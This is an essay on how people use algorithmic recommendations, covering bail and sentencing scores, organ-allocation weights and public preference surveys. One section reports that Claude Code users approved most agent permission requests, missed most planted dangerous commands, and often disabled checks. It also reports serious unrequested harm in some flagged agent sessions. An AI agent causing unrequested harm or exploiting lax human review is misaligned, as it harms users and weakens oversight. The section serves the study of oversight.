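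This is the best evidence that people shown a score still apply a value of their own. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the pattern of departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". They found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration, as one would expect if judges declined to use one of the score's most informative inputs. In the 2019 version, they also considered whether prison itself was making offenders worse and found no sign of it. Another possible explanation is that the scores gave judges little information, since even under ideal conditions the predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

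Stevenson and Doleac expect that bail judges are also lenient with young defendants, so the New York bail study may have counted some deliberate leniency as error.

However, a consistent pattern of departures may not reflect a value that anyone would defend. Racial disparities grew in the Virginia courts where the scores had most influence, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. This difference was as systematic as the leniency towards young defendants. The statistics can show that judges departed from the score for a certain group, but not whether the judges would stand by their reason if they saw the pattern.

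The state's scores for sex offenders led to shorter sentences overall, even though the guidelines allowed a high score to lengthen a sentence but didn't allow a low score to shorten one. In interviews, judges said that a judge faces far worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score reduced the political risk of leniency that judges already favoured.

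### A recommendation changes who gets the blame

Kentucky provides a better test of the idea that judges use scores to protect themselves from blame. Judges there set bail over the phone, in a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. The officer could mention whether a points checklist rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The checklist stayed the same, so a judge who already knew the rating learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

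Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, before and after a law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from about 31%. It barely changed among high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Part of the rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk ratings until the law made officers report them. Albright estimates that judges had used the ratings in about 80% of cases before the change. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30–40% more common among defendants close to the cutoff. The earlier figures are less certain than the later ones because the data cover less than three months before the law took effect.

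If judges used the recommendation only as information, it should have had no effect. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the blame for a mistake. A judge who releases someone without money bail takes the blame if that person commits a crime, but less of it if the legislature recommended the release. In Albright's model, the judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of being blamed > chance that money bail leads to detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone.

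Suppose, with invented figures, that money bail leads to detention half the time, and that the judge gives a weight of 1 to avoiding detention and 2 to avoiding blame. The judge then sets money bail when the chance of misconduct is above 25%. If the recommendation reduces the weight on blame to 1.25, that threshold rises to 40%. The judge no longer sets money bail for defendants between 25% and 40%, even though the forecast and the judge's view of what defendants deserve are the same.

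Other explanations fit the figures. A judge who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, although a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough. Judges may also have thought elected legislators were entitled to a say in how many people the state jails. The study can't distinguish respect for the legislature from relief at sharing the blame.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers more direct evidence about blame by examining bail judges who face competitive elections. Just before an election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges probably followed these recommendations more often because a visible mistake would hurt them more just before an election. They are unlikely to have changed their principles for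 a few weeks or become better at forecasting.

Judges can also use a score without deferring to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who does this still decides the outcome, but counting how often judges agree with the score would misclassify the decision as deference.

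In Kentucky, though, some authority did pass to whoever set the cutoff between moderate and high risk. About 90% of cases fell below it, while judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. On the checklist's scale of 0 to 24, the legislature recommended leniency for scores below 14. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and a cutoff of 2 would have meant recommending that they be harsher. The predictions would have been the same under any of these cutoffs. Kentucky's cutoff at least came from elected legislators, but Albright's explanation doesn't depend on that. A vendor's default could offer the same protection to an official who follows it.

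### Departures that may be mistakes

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether seeing a score makes a judge more accurate. At first hearings after an arrest, a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation for or against cash bail and the defendant's scores from the Public Safety Assessment, which are based on age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from the trial.

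The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The judge imposed cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases either way. The rate of wrong decisions didn't change either, whether the researchers measured it by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

Replacing the judge with either the recommendation or a large language model would have led to worse decisions. With the recommendation, the main problem would have been unnecessary cash bail. Since the judge and the recommendation differed only in the cases where the judge departed from it, those departures were improvements on balance by this measure, though many were wrong.

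Even comparing the accuracy of people and software requires a value judgement, because how much better the judge did depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) calculate the thresholds in an earlier version of the paper, which covers 1,891 cases. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge over the recommendation if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it favours the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by a violent crime. Below those ratios, the trial doesn't establish that the judge does better.

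Like the New York bail study, the trial counts a release out of mercy as an error if it ends badly, so it can't show whether the judge had another aim.

Evidence from another court system supports the view that overrides are often errors. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random choices. Judges there are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who overrides the score for another reason is breaking the rules as well as losing accuracy. "Error" is therefore a fairer description of these overrides than of those in Virginia, where sentencing has several legitimate purposes. Fear of blame could still explain some of the overrides.

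In *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a judge may override a score because of something relevant that the program has no record of, such as remorse, or because of something irrelevant, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. They conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, that judges override them often, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help.

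The tools in these studies are also simple by current standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most rely on older statistical formulas, and they could identify only one advanced machine learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A judge who hears "moderate risk" over the phone is in a very different position from an official who reads a fluent page of reasons from a language model.

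### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for carrying out long coding tasks on its own, traditionally asked the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but didn't know what the evaluation was about.

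People caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only 6 that auto mode missed, so having a person review everything as well would have raised the total from 937 to 943 and still missed 110.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In this case, the large number of permission requests seems to have made it worse. Anthropic called this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many users also avoided the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.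 A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team accounts in August 2026. It has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work for hours without interruption, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their mode, so part of that gap may reflect differences in the users or their tasks. The planted commands are much better evidence because everybody faced the same test.

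The same users rejected 39% of plans when Claude Code asked them to approve a plan for a whole task. Some probably wanted a different result and others had spotted a technical mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often people applied their own values. But it does show that these users object much more readily to a plan than to its individual steps. By analogy, an ambulance board choosing between station plans may exercise more judgement than a dispatcher who approves 200 assignments in a shift, even if the software shows both the tradeoff equally clearly.

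Older research on human–AI teams gives similar reasons for caution. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which pools earlier experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines whether the usual design of such experiments partly explains this result. People who see the right answer after each case can learn how accurate they and the system are, and when to trust which.

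A dispatcher could get feedback of that kind, at least on arrival times, but the board mostly can't. If it builds plan C, it will never observe how long rural patients would have waited under plan A. Its members also can't learn from any feedback that they gave rural patients the wrong weight.

There is also direct evidence that judges miss errors in the advice they receive. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on cases where somebody had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low still influenced the sentences, even though the judges had the final say and the case in front of them.

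### Adding a plan can change the vote

None of these studies asked people to choose from a Pareto frontier. The nearest evidence comes from consumer research. Since the early 1980s, experiments have shown that adding a product to a list can change people's choices among the original products. Experimenters usually add a "decoy", a product that is clearly worse than one of the originals but not clearly worse than its rival. Few people choose the decoy, but it tends to draw buyers towards the original that is clearly better than it.

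The consultant's plan D is an accidental decoy. Plan A clearly beats it, but plan C doesn't, because C's mean is slower than D's. A board that sees all four plans may therefore lean towards A because it clearly beats one of the others. Adding D also changed the top plan in the software's weighted sum from C to A. If the board switched to A too, its vote and the software's ranking would seem to confirm each other, even though adding D was not a good reason for either to change.

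People also tend to favour an option in the middle of a range, which researchers call the compromise effect. Plan B can never win under a weighted sum of straight-line scores, but a board might choose it largely because A and C look extreme. The planners could shift that advantage to plan C by adding a fourth plan with a mean of 10 minutes and a rural figure of 18. Choosing the middle can be reasonable, since members may sincerely want to spare both town and country the worst result. But if they chose B from three plans and C from four, with the same forecasts, neither vote would clearly reflect a settled view about rural minutes.

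Decoys seem to work best when people compare numbers in a table, and some later experiments with pictures found little or no effect. Board papers consist largely of numbers in tables, but a board that argues over a decision for months may be less suggestible than a shopper. Software that removes every plan off the Pareto frontier would remove decoy D before the meeting, but it wouldn't stop people from preferring the middle option among the remaining plans.

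### What a decisive experiment would measure

A better experiment would use people who actually make the decision, such as members of ambulance boards, and measure their values before showing them any software. Researchers could ask each member to choose between many pairs of unlabelled plans, then work out how many rural minutes that member would trade for one minute of mean response. The choice between plans A and C switches at a rate of 5, so a member whose rate is 4 should prefer C and one whose rate is 6 should prefer A.

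Some weeks later, each member would see the same plans in a randomly chosen display. The display would show the bare figures, highlight plan A, highlight plan C, or add plan D. Some copies would contain a planted error, such as a table that lists plan C's rural time as 20 minutes when the simulation in the appendix gives 26. The share of members who noticed the error would measure how reliably they catch mistakes, since the right answer would not be in dispute.

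The researchers would compare each member's vote with the rate that member had shown earlier, to measure whether members apply their own values. Suppose 60% vote for A when the software highlights A, and 40% when it highlights C. The highlighting then changes the vote for A by 20 percentage points. If only members with rates near 5 changed their votes, the highlighting settled choices that were already close, but if members with rates of 3 or 8 did too, it overrode what they had said they wanted.

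Finally, the researchers would measure everyone's rate again, using new pairs of plans with no highlighting. A member who moved from 4 to 6 after seeing A highlighted may have taken on the priorities built into the software. But people also learn what they want by facing real choices, so the researchers should compare these members with others who saw only the figures. If the two groups' rates moved by different amounts, the highlighting had an effect beyond that of thinking about the plans. The researchers could test everyone again a few months later to see whether the change lasted, then show members both of their answers and ask which one they stood by.

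The court studies suggest another variation, in which the researchers tell some members that their votes will be public and others that their votes will be secret. If the highlighting had much more effect on public votes, members would be using the software mainly as cover, as the judges seem to have done before an election. Asking members for their rates in advance might make them stick to those rates, so one group should vote without being asked.

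## Who should settle the tradeoff, and at what stage

An experiment on ambulance board members could show whether their votes are their own, but not whether the board should be choosing between plans A and C at all, or how often. The board could set a weight once and let software apply it for ten years. Dispatchers could weigh town against country on each call. Or the service could ask residents how much a rural minute is worth and build their answers into the software.

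A dispatcher may know that a road has flooded or that the caller's neighbour is a nurse, which a stored weight can't take into account. If the board sets the weight, decisions are more consistent and the public knows whom to blame. Residents have a strong claim to decide because they are the ones who wait for help. They also disagree, so somebody has to choose a way of combining their answers.

American organ transplantation offers some evidence on each of these arrangements.

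### Livers: hundreds of rules and no recommendation

Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, the companion site to their 2019 article on sharing donated livers, describe seven kinds of rule. Some divide the country into districts, and others draw circles around the donor's hospital. The rule with a penalty for distance deals with the most urgent category first, then ranks all other patients in the country by

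score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor's hospital.

The weight λ sets how much each nautical mile lowers a patient's score, and distance doesn't count if λ is zero. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 400 nautical miles away, and another has an urgency of 30 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.02, the distant patient scores 35 − 8 = 27 and the nearby one scores 30 − 1 = 29, so the nearby patient gets the liver. If λ is 0.01, the scores are 31 and 29.5, and the liver goes to the sicker patient.

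The researchers ran each version of each rule 20 times on data about patients and organs from 2010 and 2011. They recorded deaths, travel, and how much regions differed in how ill patients had to be to get a liver. Wang recounts that policymakers could then use the plotted results to choose among the Pareto-efficient rules.

The researchers had to decide how to measure regional equality, even though they didn't have to say how many deaths it is worth. Their measure covers only patients who receive a liver, so someone who lives too far from a transplant centre to join the waiting list doesn't affect the plotted inequality. *Current Burden of and Geographic Disparities in Liver Mortality* points out that more than a tenth of Americans live in rural areas, while most transplant centres are in cities. It also describes "acuity circles", one of the seven kinds of rule, as the policy then in use.

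### Lungs: from a curve to a weight

In 2018 the contractor that runs the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) decided to move its policies to "continuous distribution", which gives each patient a single score calculated as a weighted sum. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the network chose the weights for lungs. The score has six parts: expected survival with a transplant, expected survival without one, distance, how hard the patient is to match biologically, whether the patient is a child, and whether they have ever been a living donor.

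The network's committees had usually picked settings, simulated them, and adjusted whatever looked bad. For lungs, a team from MIT and the contractor reversed the order, so that people first debated the results they wanted and software then found weights to produce them. In one example, a user of the team's dashboard could ask for the fewest deaths, with a median journey of no more than 200 nautical miles and no fall in the transplant rate for young children. Within seconds the program returned weights that lowered simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

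The team drew a curve to study the weight on distance. For each limit on travel, the curve showed the policy with the fewest deaths on the waiting list that kept disparities between groups no worse than before. The old policy was well off the curve, since a different policy could prevent more than 100 deaths a year with no extra travel. The team saw a bend in the curve at a distance weight of about 10%. The lung committee chose 10%, the network's board approved it, and the policy took effect in March 2023.

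Choosing the weight at the bend requires a judgment about how much extra travel is acceptable to prevent a death, even though the bend looks like a technical finding. Papalexopoulos and colleagues write that weights below 10% lengthened journeys without significantly reducing mortality, and someone had to decide what counted as significant. A person who thinks any avoidable death justifies a longer flight would have chosen a lower weight. Unless a curve has a sharp corner, where it seems to bend also depends on the scale of the axes. The committee adopted weights that the analysts had highlighted. The simulator used data from 2009 to 2011.

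Even so, committee members could see the curve and choose a different point on it, which nobody in Wisconsin could do with COMPAS. The approach has since spread to kidney allocation. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours, and a website where committee members can explore thousands of possible policies.

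### The emergency change of 2026

In early 2026, after about three years, the network's board changed the lung weights by emergency action. According to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, the new weights were meant to make placement more efficient and shorten the median journey of a donated lung. The network recalculated every lung candidate's score. Public comment was to follow the change within six months, according to the summary of the board's February meeting (OPTN, 2026).

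The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected in a letter that month. It had seen no date for the change, so patients couldn't tell how their scores or their place on the list might be affected. It was also concerned about what had become of the lung committee's unanimous recommendations.

These complaints are more about notice and authority than about how much a lung's journey should count. Because the weights were explicit, critics could point to a particular change and to the experts who had advised on it. If every hospital had followed its own habits, there would have been no single decision to object to. But explicit weights also allowed one board to reorder a national waiting list with a single decision.

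If the old curve still holds, the shorter journeys will mean more deaths on the waiting list. The board may have had newer evidence, or it may have considered factors the curve left out, such as cost. Publishing the tradeoff at least lets outsiders ask the board which reason it had.

In March the board couldn't vote because it had lost a member and no longer had the share of patient and donor representatives that the law requires, according to the OPTN (2026) meeting summary. The rule gave the people affected some protection, since the board had to restore their share before it could make another formal decision.

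### When the front line settles it again

A ranked list determines who gets an organ only if people follow it. HRSA's *A Year in Review* describes a review of "out of sequence" allocation, in which organs go to someone other than the next patient on the list. After the review, the agency told the transplant network to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had corrected the problem.

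People who skip the list may be trying to save an organ that would otherwise go to waste. But Guts and Growth's *Fairness Lost*, a medical blog post that quotes press reporting, says that hospitals receiving an open offer often choose healthier patients to improve their one-year survival figures. The report it quotes also found that organ waste had risen as the practice spread. This evidence is thin, but if it is right, hospitals have been replacing the network's weights with their own.

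Doctors can also change a patient's priority without skipping anyone. In 2018 the network gave higher priority for hearts to patients at high risk of dying on the list, including those on short-term mechanical support. Use of such support then rose more at some centres than at others, and *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* warns that this may have made access less equal.

In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) describe the problem in general terms. A strategic decision-maker, such as a minister, chooses an algorithm based on its expected effect on an objective and on a weighted sum of social statistics. A practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker in a job centre, reviews each recommendation and can change it. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the minister has no control over which values the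 system serves. Even if they can change only a small share, the minister may choose the wrong algorithm by not accounting for those changes.

Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrated this with 506 records from a standard set of housing data. They trained a program with weights of 0.5 and 0.25 on two measures of fairness, then found a wide range of other weights that would have led to the same decisions in at least 99% of cases. A reviewer who changes one decision in a hundred could therefore be applying quite different values from the minister's. But if such different weights produce nearly the same decisions, the choice among them mattered little on these data. The experiment shows that overrides could have this effect, but no real caseworkers took part, so it doesn't show whether they usually do.

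The difficulty remains even when everyone means well. Suppose the ambulance board wants town and country patients to wait equally long, and each area has its own dispatcher. The town dispatcher gets every wait down to 7 minutes, and the country dispatcher gets every wait to 20. Waits are now equal within each area, but country patients still wait 13 minutes longer than town patients. To close that gap, the dispatchers would have to coordinate or share crews.

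### Asking people what they want

The transplant network has also invited the public to help set weights. Anyone could take part in an exercise based on the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the pairwise comparison method known for rank reversals. Participants saw two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and said which mattered more, all else being equal.

If people are asked how much weight to give distance, "distance" could mean 20 miles or 2,000, so two people who agree about every real case could answer differently because they imagined different journeys. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, add that such questions confuse means with ends. People care about deaths and fairness, and may not know how a weight on distance affects either.

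In a survey about heart transplants, respondents compared the nationwide results of different policies. On one screen, the second of two policies had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first, but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged areas. Respondents could choose either policy or say that it was too close to call.

Each answer rules out some weights. If a resident prefers ambulance plan C to plan A, for example, the resident's weight on mean response must be below 0.5, and the next question can split the remaining range. The same principle applies with six aims, though the geometry is harder. The program needed about 40 questions per person on average, with a range of 17 to 74. It assumes that everyone's preferences take the form of a weighted sum, partly because Zilberstein and colleagues prove that for more general preferences, the number of questions needed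 could grow exponentially with the number of aims.

They then averaged the weights from 26 respondents and trained a program to allocate hearts using those averages. The table compares the program with current policy in a simulation of April to December 2019.

| Aim | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
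| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

Measured by the respondents' averaged weights, the new policy achieved 95% of what a planner with perfect foresight could, compared with 66% for current policy. Most of that gain was possible without a survey, since a simple rule that gives each heart to whoever is expected to gain the most life years scored 92%. The survey mainly improved fairness, as the simple rule reached only 60.8% of patients from disadvantaged areas.

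The paper's title refers to human values, but the respondents came from academic communities, and the study dropped people who didn't finish. Patients might well answer differently. The weights also described the respondents imperfectly. Each person answered ten extra questions, and their own weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly. Some of the misses must be carelessness, and some may be pairs that the respondent couldn't rank, because the method treats "too close to call" as a tie. Among the 13 people who explained their choices in words, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers and the best language model that read the explanations predicted 79.2%, a difference of four answers out of 130.

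### Does averaging settle the disagreement?

The average weight on hard-to-match patients was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Weights cannot be negative, so a spread that wide suggests that a few people cared a great deal about these patients and most cared very little. The average may therefore be a weight that nobody thought was right.

Averaging people's weights can also select a plan that most of them oppose. Suppose ten residents advise the ambulance service. Six put a weight of 0.25 on mean response time, and four put 0.9 on it. The average is 0.51, so the software picks plan A, although six of them prefer plan C.

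The answer also depends on how each resident's weights are scaled before averaging, which few residents would think to ask about. In this example, each person's two weights add up to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues instead scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, though they mention that one could do it the other way. Both methods treat every resident alike, but with their scaling, the same ten residents' preferences would give mean response about 49% of the total weight, and plan C would win.

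Averaging therefore replaces an argument about rural minutes with a choice of formula. That choice is also a value judgment, because it determines how much a person with one strong concern counts relative to a person with several moderate ones. If the service surveys people but publishes only the final weight, it again hides their disagreement.

People with different priorities sometimes prefer the same option. The new heart policy beats the current one on every aim in the table except distance, so anyone who gives distance little weight should prefer it, however they weigh the other aims. An organisation can check for this by scoring the options with each respondent's own weights before it averages them. If nearly everyone's weights favour the same option, the averaging formula hardly matters. If the weights favour different options, the organisation can publish the split and have an accountable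 body vote.

*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* suggests another weakness of surveys, since public preferences alone may not solve the problem. It draws on the medical ethicist Robert Veatch, who ranked justice above producing the most benefit. On that view, preferences count only within limits set by equal treatment. Someone still has to decide what those limits are, but the treatment of hard-to-match patients would no longer depend on how many respondents happened to think of them.

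### What 777 people thought of automated decisions

In the heart study, people chose between policies. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) recruited 777 Americans online and asked whether they would accept automation at all. Each person rated a human decision and an automated one in one of four settings.

| Setting | Found a human decision acceptable | Found an automated decision acceptable |
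|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

People significantly preferred human decisions in every setting except insurance. They valued someone who could consider more than the numbers, such as a lender who understands why an immigrant has a short credit history. But they worried that prejudice, sales quotas and bad moods could sway human decisions, and many praised software for treating everyone alike.

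When a system could be either accurate or fair, between 68% and 80% of participants chose accuracy, depending on the setting. The setting mattered more when fairness conflicted with privacy, where the risk was that an employee could find out whose sensitive data had trained the system. Fairness came first for 76% of participants for job applications and 63% for prison sentences, but 60% put privacy first for mortgages. A single national weight on privacy would therefore override many people's views in one setting or another.

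The preference for accuracy is less alarming than it sounds. In the survey, the bias favoured brunettes, a much milder wrong than racial discrimination, and the fairest option gave everyone "highly incorrect" results. Several participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another. Bosri and colleagues acknowledge that other wording might have changed the answers. They also removed the neutral option after a pilot, so people who found a choice too hard had to pick a side or skip the question.

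The study doesn't show who should set the weights. A mortgage applicant can want a person to hear their case and still want Parliament or Congress to decide which facts the lender may consider.

### Sorting decisions by how much they depend on values

The right stage may depend on the kind of decision. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sorts the work of American agencies by how much it depends on values. Deciding high-volume cases, such as benefit claims, mostly means applying existing rules to facts. Setting technical rules, such as air-quality standards, combines difficult science with judgments about cost. Other decisions, such as how to balance a drug's safety against patients' access to it, depend mainly on values that reasonable people dispute.

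Caputo expects AI to help most with benefit claims, where it could process applications and explain refusals. For technical rules, it could make long scientific records easier to check. For disputed values, it should show who would win and lose and leave the decision to democratic institutions. Otherwise it risks "values laundering", in which a system's apparent neutrality hides a moral choice. An agency that sincerely believes its software is objective could do this, whereas agency laundering requires an official who is trying to dodge responsibility.

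Caputo's groups work better for sorting the stages of a decision than whole subjects. Organ allocation, for example, belongs in all of them. Ranking patients for a lung is routine, simulating a policy is technical, and deciding how much weight to give distance is a dispute about values. A benefits office that treats all its work as routine may miss the value judgment in a fraud threshold, as the Department of Agriculture did with its food-stamp software.

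### A fair procedure

When calculation can't settle a dispute over values, people may still agree on how to decide it. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) offers public bodies a procedure for this and applies it to the Swedish employment service. The service uses a neural network to sort jobseekers by how close they are to finding work, which affects the support they get. Caseworkers make the formal decision but have limited room to depart from the network's result. The network was right 68% of the time, and a simpler model that people could understand was right 66%. Across 100,000 decisions, the network would get 2,000 more right, but Swedish law requires officials to justify their decisions.

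The service should first drop any system that isn't Pareto-efficient, and any that does worse on every reasonable reading of a vague word such as "fair". It can also drop a system that is definitely worse than some alternative, even if nobody can rank all the others. None of these tests removes either Swedish model, because one is more accurate and the other is easier to explain.

The people concerned should then deliberate and vote. De Fine Licht wants the body in charge to publish its reasons, to rely on reasons that others could accept, and to include those affected, with help for people who aren't used to such debates. People must be able to appeal and have the decision revised, and somebody must enforce these requirements. The idea comes from John Rawls's "pure procedural justice", in which a result is just because the process was fair.

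The first lung policy met these standards fairly well. The emergency change did worse because public comment came afterwards, although the board can still revise the weights. One weakness of this approach is that people who dispute the result can also dispute who took part in the decision. It is also slow. Caputo notes that American regulators took three years to change one number in the standard for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments. Patients waiting for lungs may not have three years, so an emergency route is reasonable if the decision expires unless a fuller process confirms it.

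De Fine Licht would reserve the full procedure for major policies and leave routine conflicts to front-line managers and technical staff. That can work only if someone tracks their decisions. If Swedish caseworkers regularly override the tool for single parents, they are gradually changing national policy, and the service needs to know so that it can correct them or change the tool.

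## Designs and laws meant to keep the decision with people

Swedish caseworkers can change national policy through individual overrides, and a vendor can set a county's policy on rural patients before anyone there has seen the software. Researchers have proposed addressing these problems by changing the software or how public bodies adopt it. Legislators and courts have also written rules on human involvement. Most of the designs have had little testing, and most of the laws require a competent person to be present but don't require anyone to approve the weights the software gives to competing values.

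### Contestable design

Mulligan and Bamberger want public bodies to use contestable software, which shows staff its assumptions and lets them dispute its results as they work. They contrast this with software that only explains its output. An explanation usually gives one fixed message, and an official who disagrees has to go outside the system to appeal or request an exception. Contestable software would record the disagreement and use it to improve the model.

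Mulligan and Bamberger propose that software show staff the values built into it. HunchLab, a predictive policing program, lets each community decide how much more important it is to stop a murder than a burglary. Communities can also account for patrols deterring some crimes, such as those committed indoors, less than others. Mulligan and Bamberger would treat the confidence threshold in Amazon's Rekognition the same way. Staff would see it prominently on the screen, could change it, and would have to choose a value during setup instead of accepting a default.

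Letting users choose a system's settings addresses the problem of settings that nobody chose, but it also lets those users set policy. If each police station picks its own threshold, one may investigate people on an 80% match while another waits for 99%. A police board could avoid this by setting the threshold itself and letting officers see it but not change it. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) restates a principle that designers should preserve flexibility wherever possible instead of fixing values. The principle doesn't specify whether the board or the officers should have that flexibility.

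Contestable software would also prompt people to check its output, including output that looks normal. In one study of mammograms, radiologists closely examined films that software had marked as possible cancers, and caught many false alarms. They rarely gave the same attention to films marked normal, so they also missed nearly all the cancers the software had missed. Catching false alarms also encouraged them to think the software was overcautious. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a similar pattern among lawyers who use software to sort documents.

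Having people review only the alerts changes the tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases. If dispatchers review each predicted cardiac arrest but none of the calls the software didn't flag, they will remove some false alarms and may cancel some correct alerts, but they can't find any missed cases. The effect is similar to raising the decision threshold, although nobody has decided to raise it.

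Research on aviation automation found that periodically handing a task back to a person reduced complacency and improved attention afterwards. Showing how uncertain a system is can improve decisions, particularly when people also get feedback. It can also make users feel more responsible. In a study of bus-arrival apps, some riders said they would blame themselves more for missing a bus if the app had shown its uncertainty. That feeling may encourage a dispatcher to check the system's output, but it may also make it easier for an employer to blame her. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion can also improve results.

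Mulligan and Bamberger want designers to let people argue over contested values such as fairness. Google's What-If Tool lets people apply different definitions of fairness to a model and compare the results. A similar simulation of COMPAS could have let people who can't read the formulas join the dispute over its fairness. But the studies supporting contestable design mostly test individual features. They don't show that a public body adopts policies closer to what its public wants when its system has adjustable weights.

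### Running several weightings at once

Wang proposes a way for software to find the choices that people most need to see. The program would contain several preference functions, each with a different but permissible set of weights. If they all rank the same option first, the program chooses it. Otherwise, it reports that the choice is hard and can pass it to a person.

The table below applies this to the three ambulance plans. Each row gives their totals under one weight on mean response time, using the straight-line scores from the original example.

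| Weight on mean response | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | C |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | C |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | C |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A and C |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | A |

If the permissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, the program flags a hard choice because the top plan changes within that range. If they run from 0.1 to 0.3, it chooses C without alerting anyone. It never proposes the compromise, plan B, in either case, because no weighted sum ranks B first. To propose B, the program would need some preference functions that aren't weighted sums.

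The method passes the small improvement test. If plan A's mean response time drops from 7.0 minutes to 6.9, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 still produce different rankings, so the choice remains hard.

But somebody still has to choose the range. Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 treat one minute of mean response as worth about 3.3 to 7.5 rural minutes, while weights from 0.1 to 0.3 treat it as worth about 0.6 to 2.1. A vendor who chose the lower range would have decided in favour of rural patients, and the board would never have heard about the choice. A very wide range would flag almost everything and leave people with too many decisions to examine properly.

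Rescaling can also make the program stop flagging a choice as hard. Once plan D stretches the rural scale, plan A wins at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so the program would treat the choice as easy. Fixed scales would prevent this.

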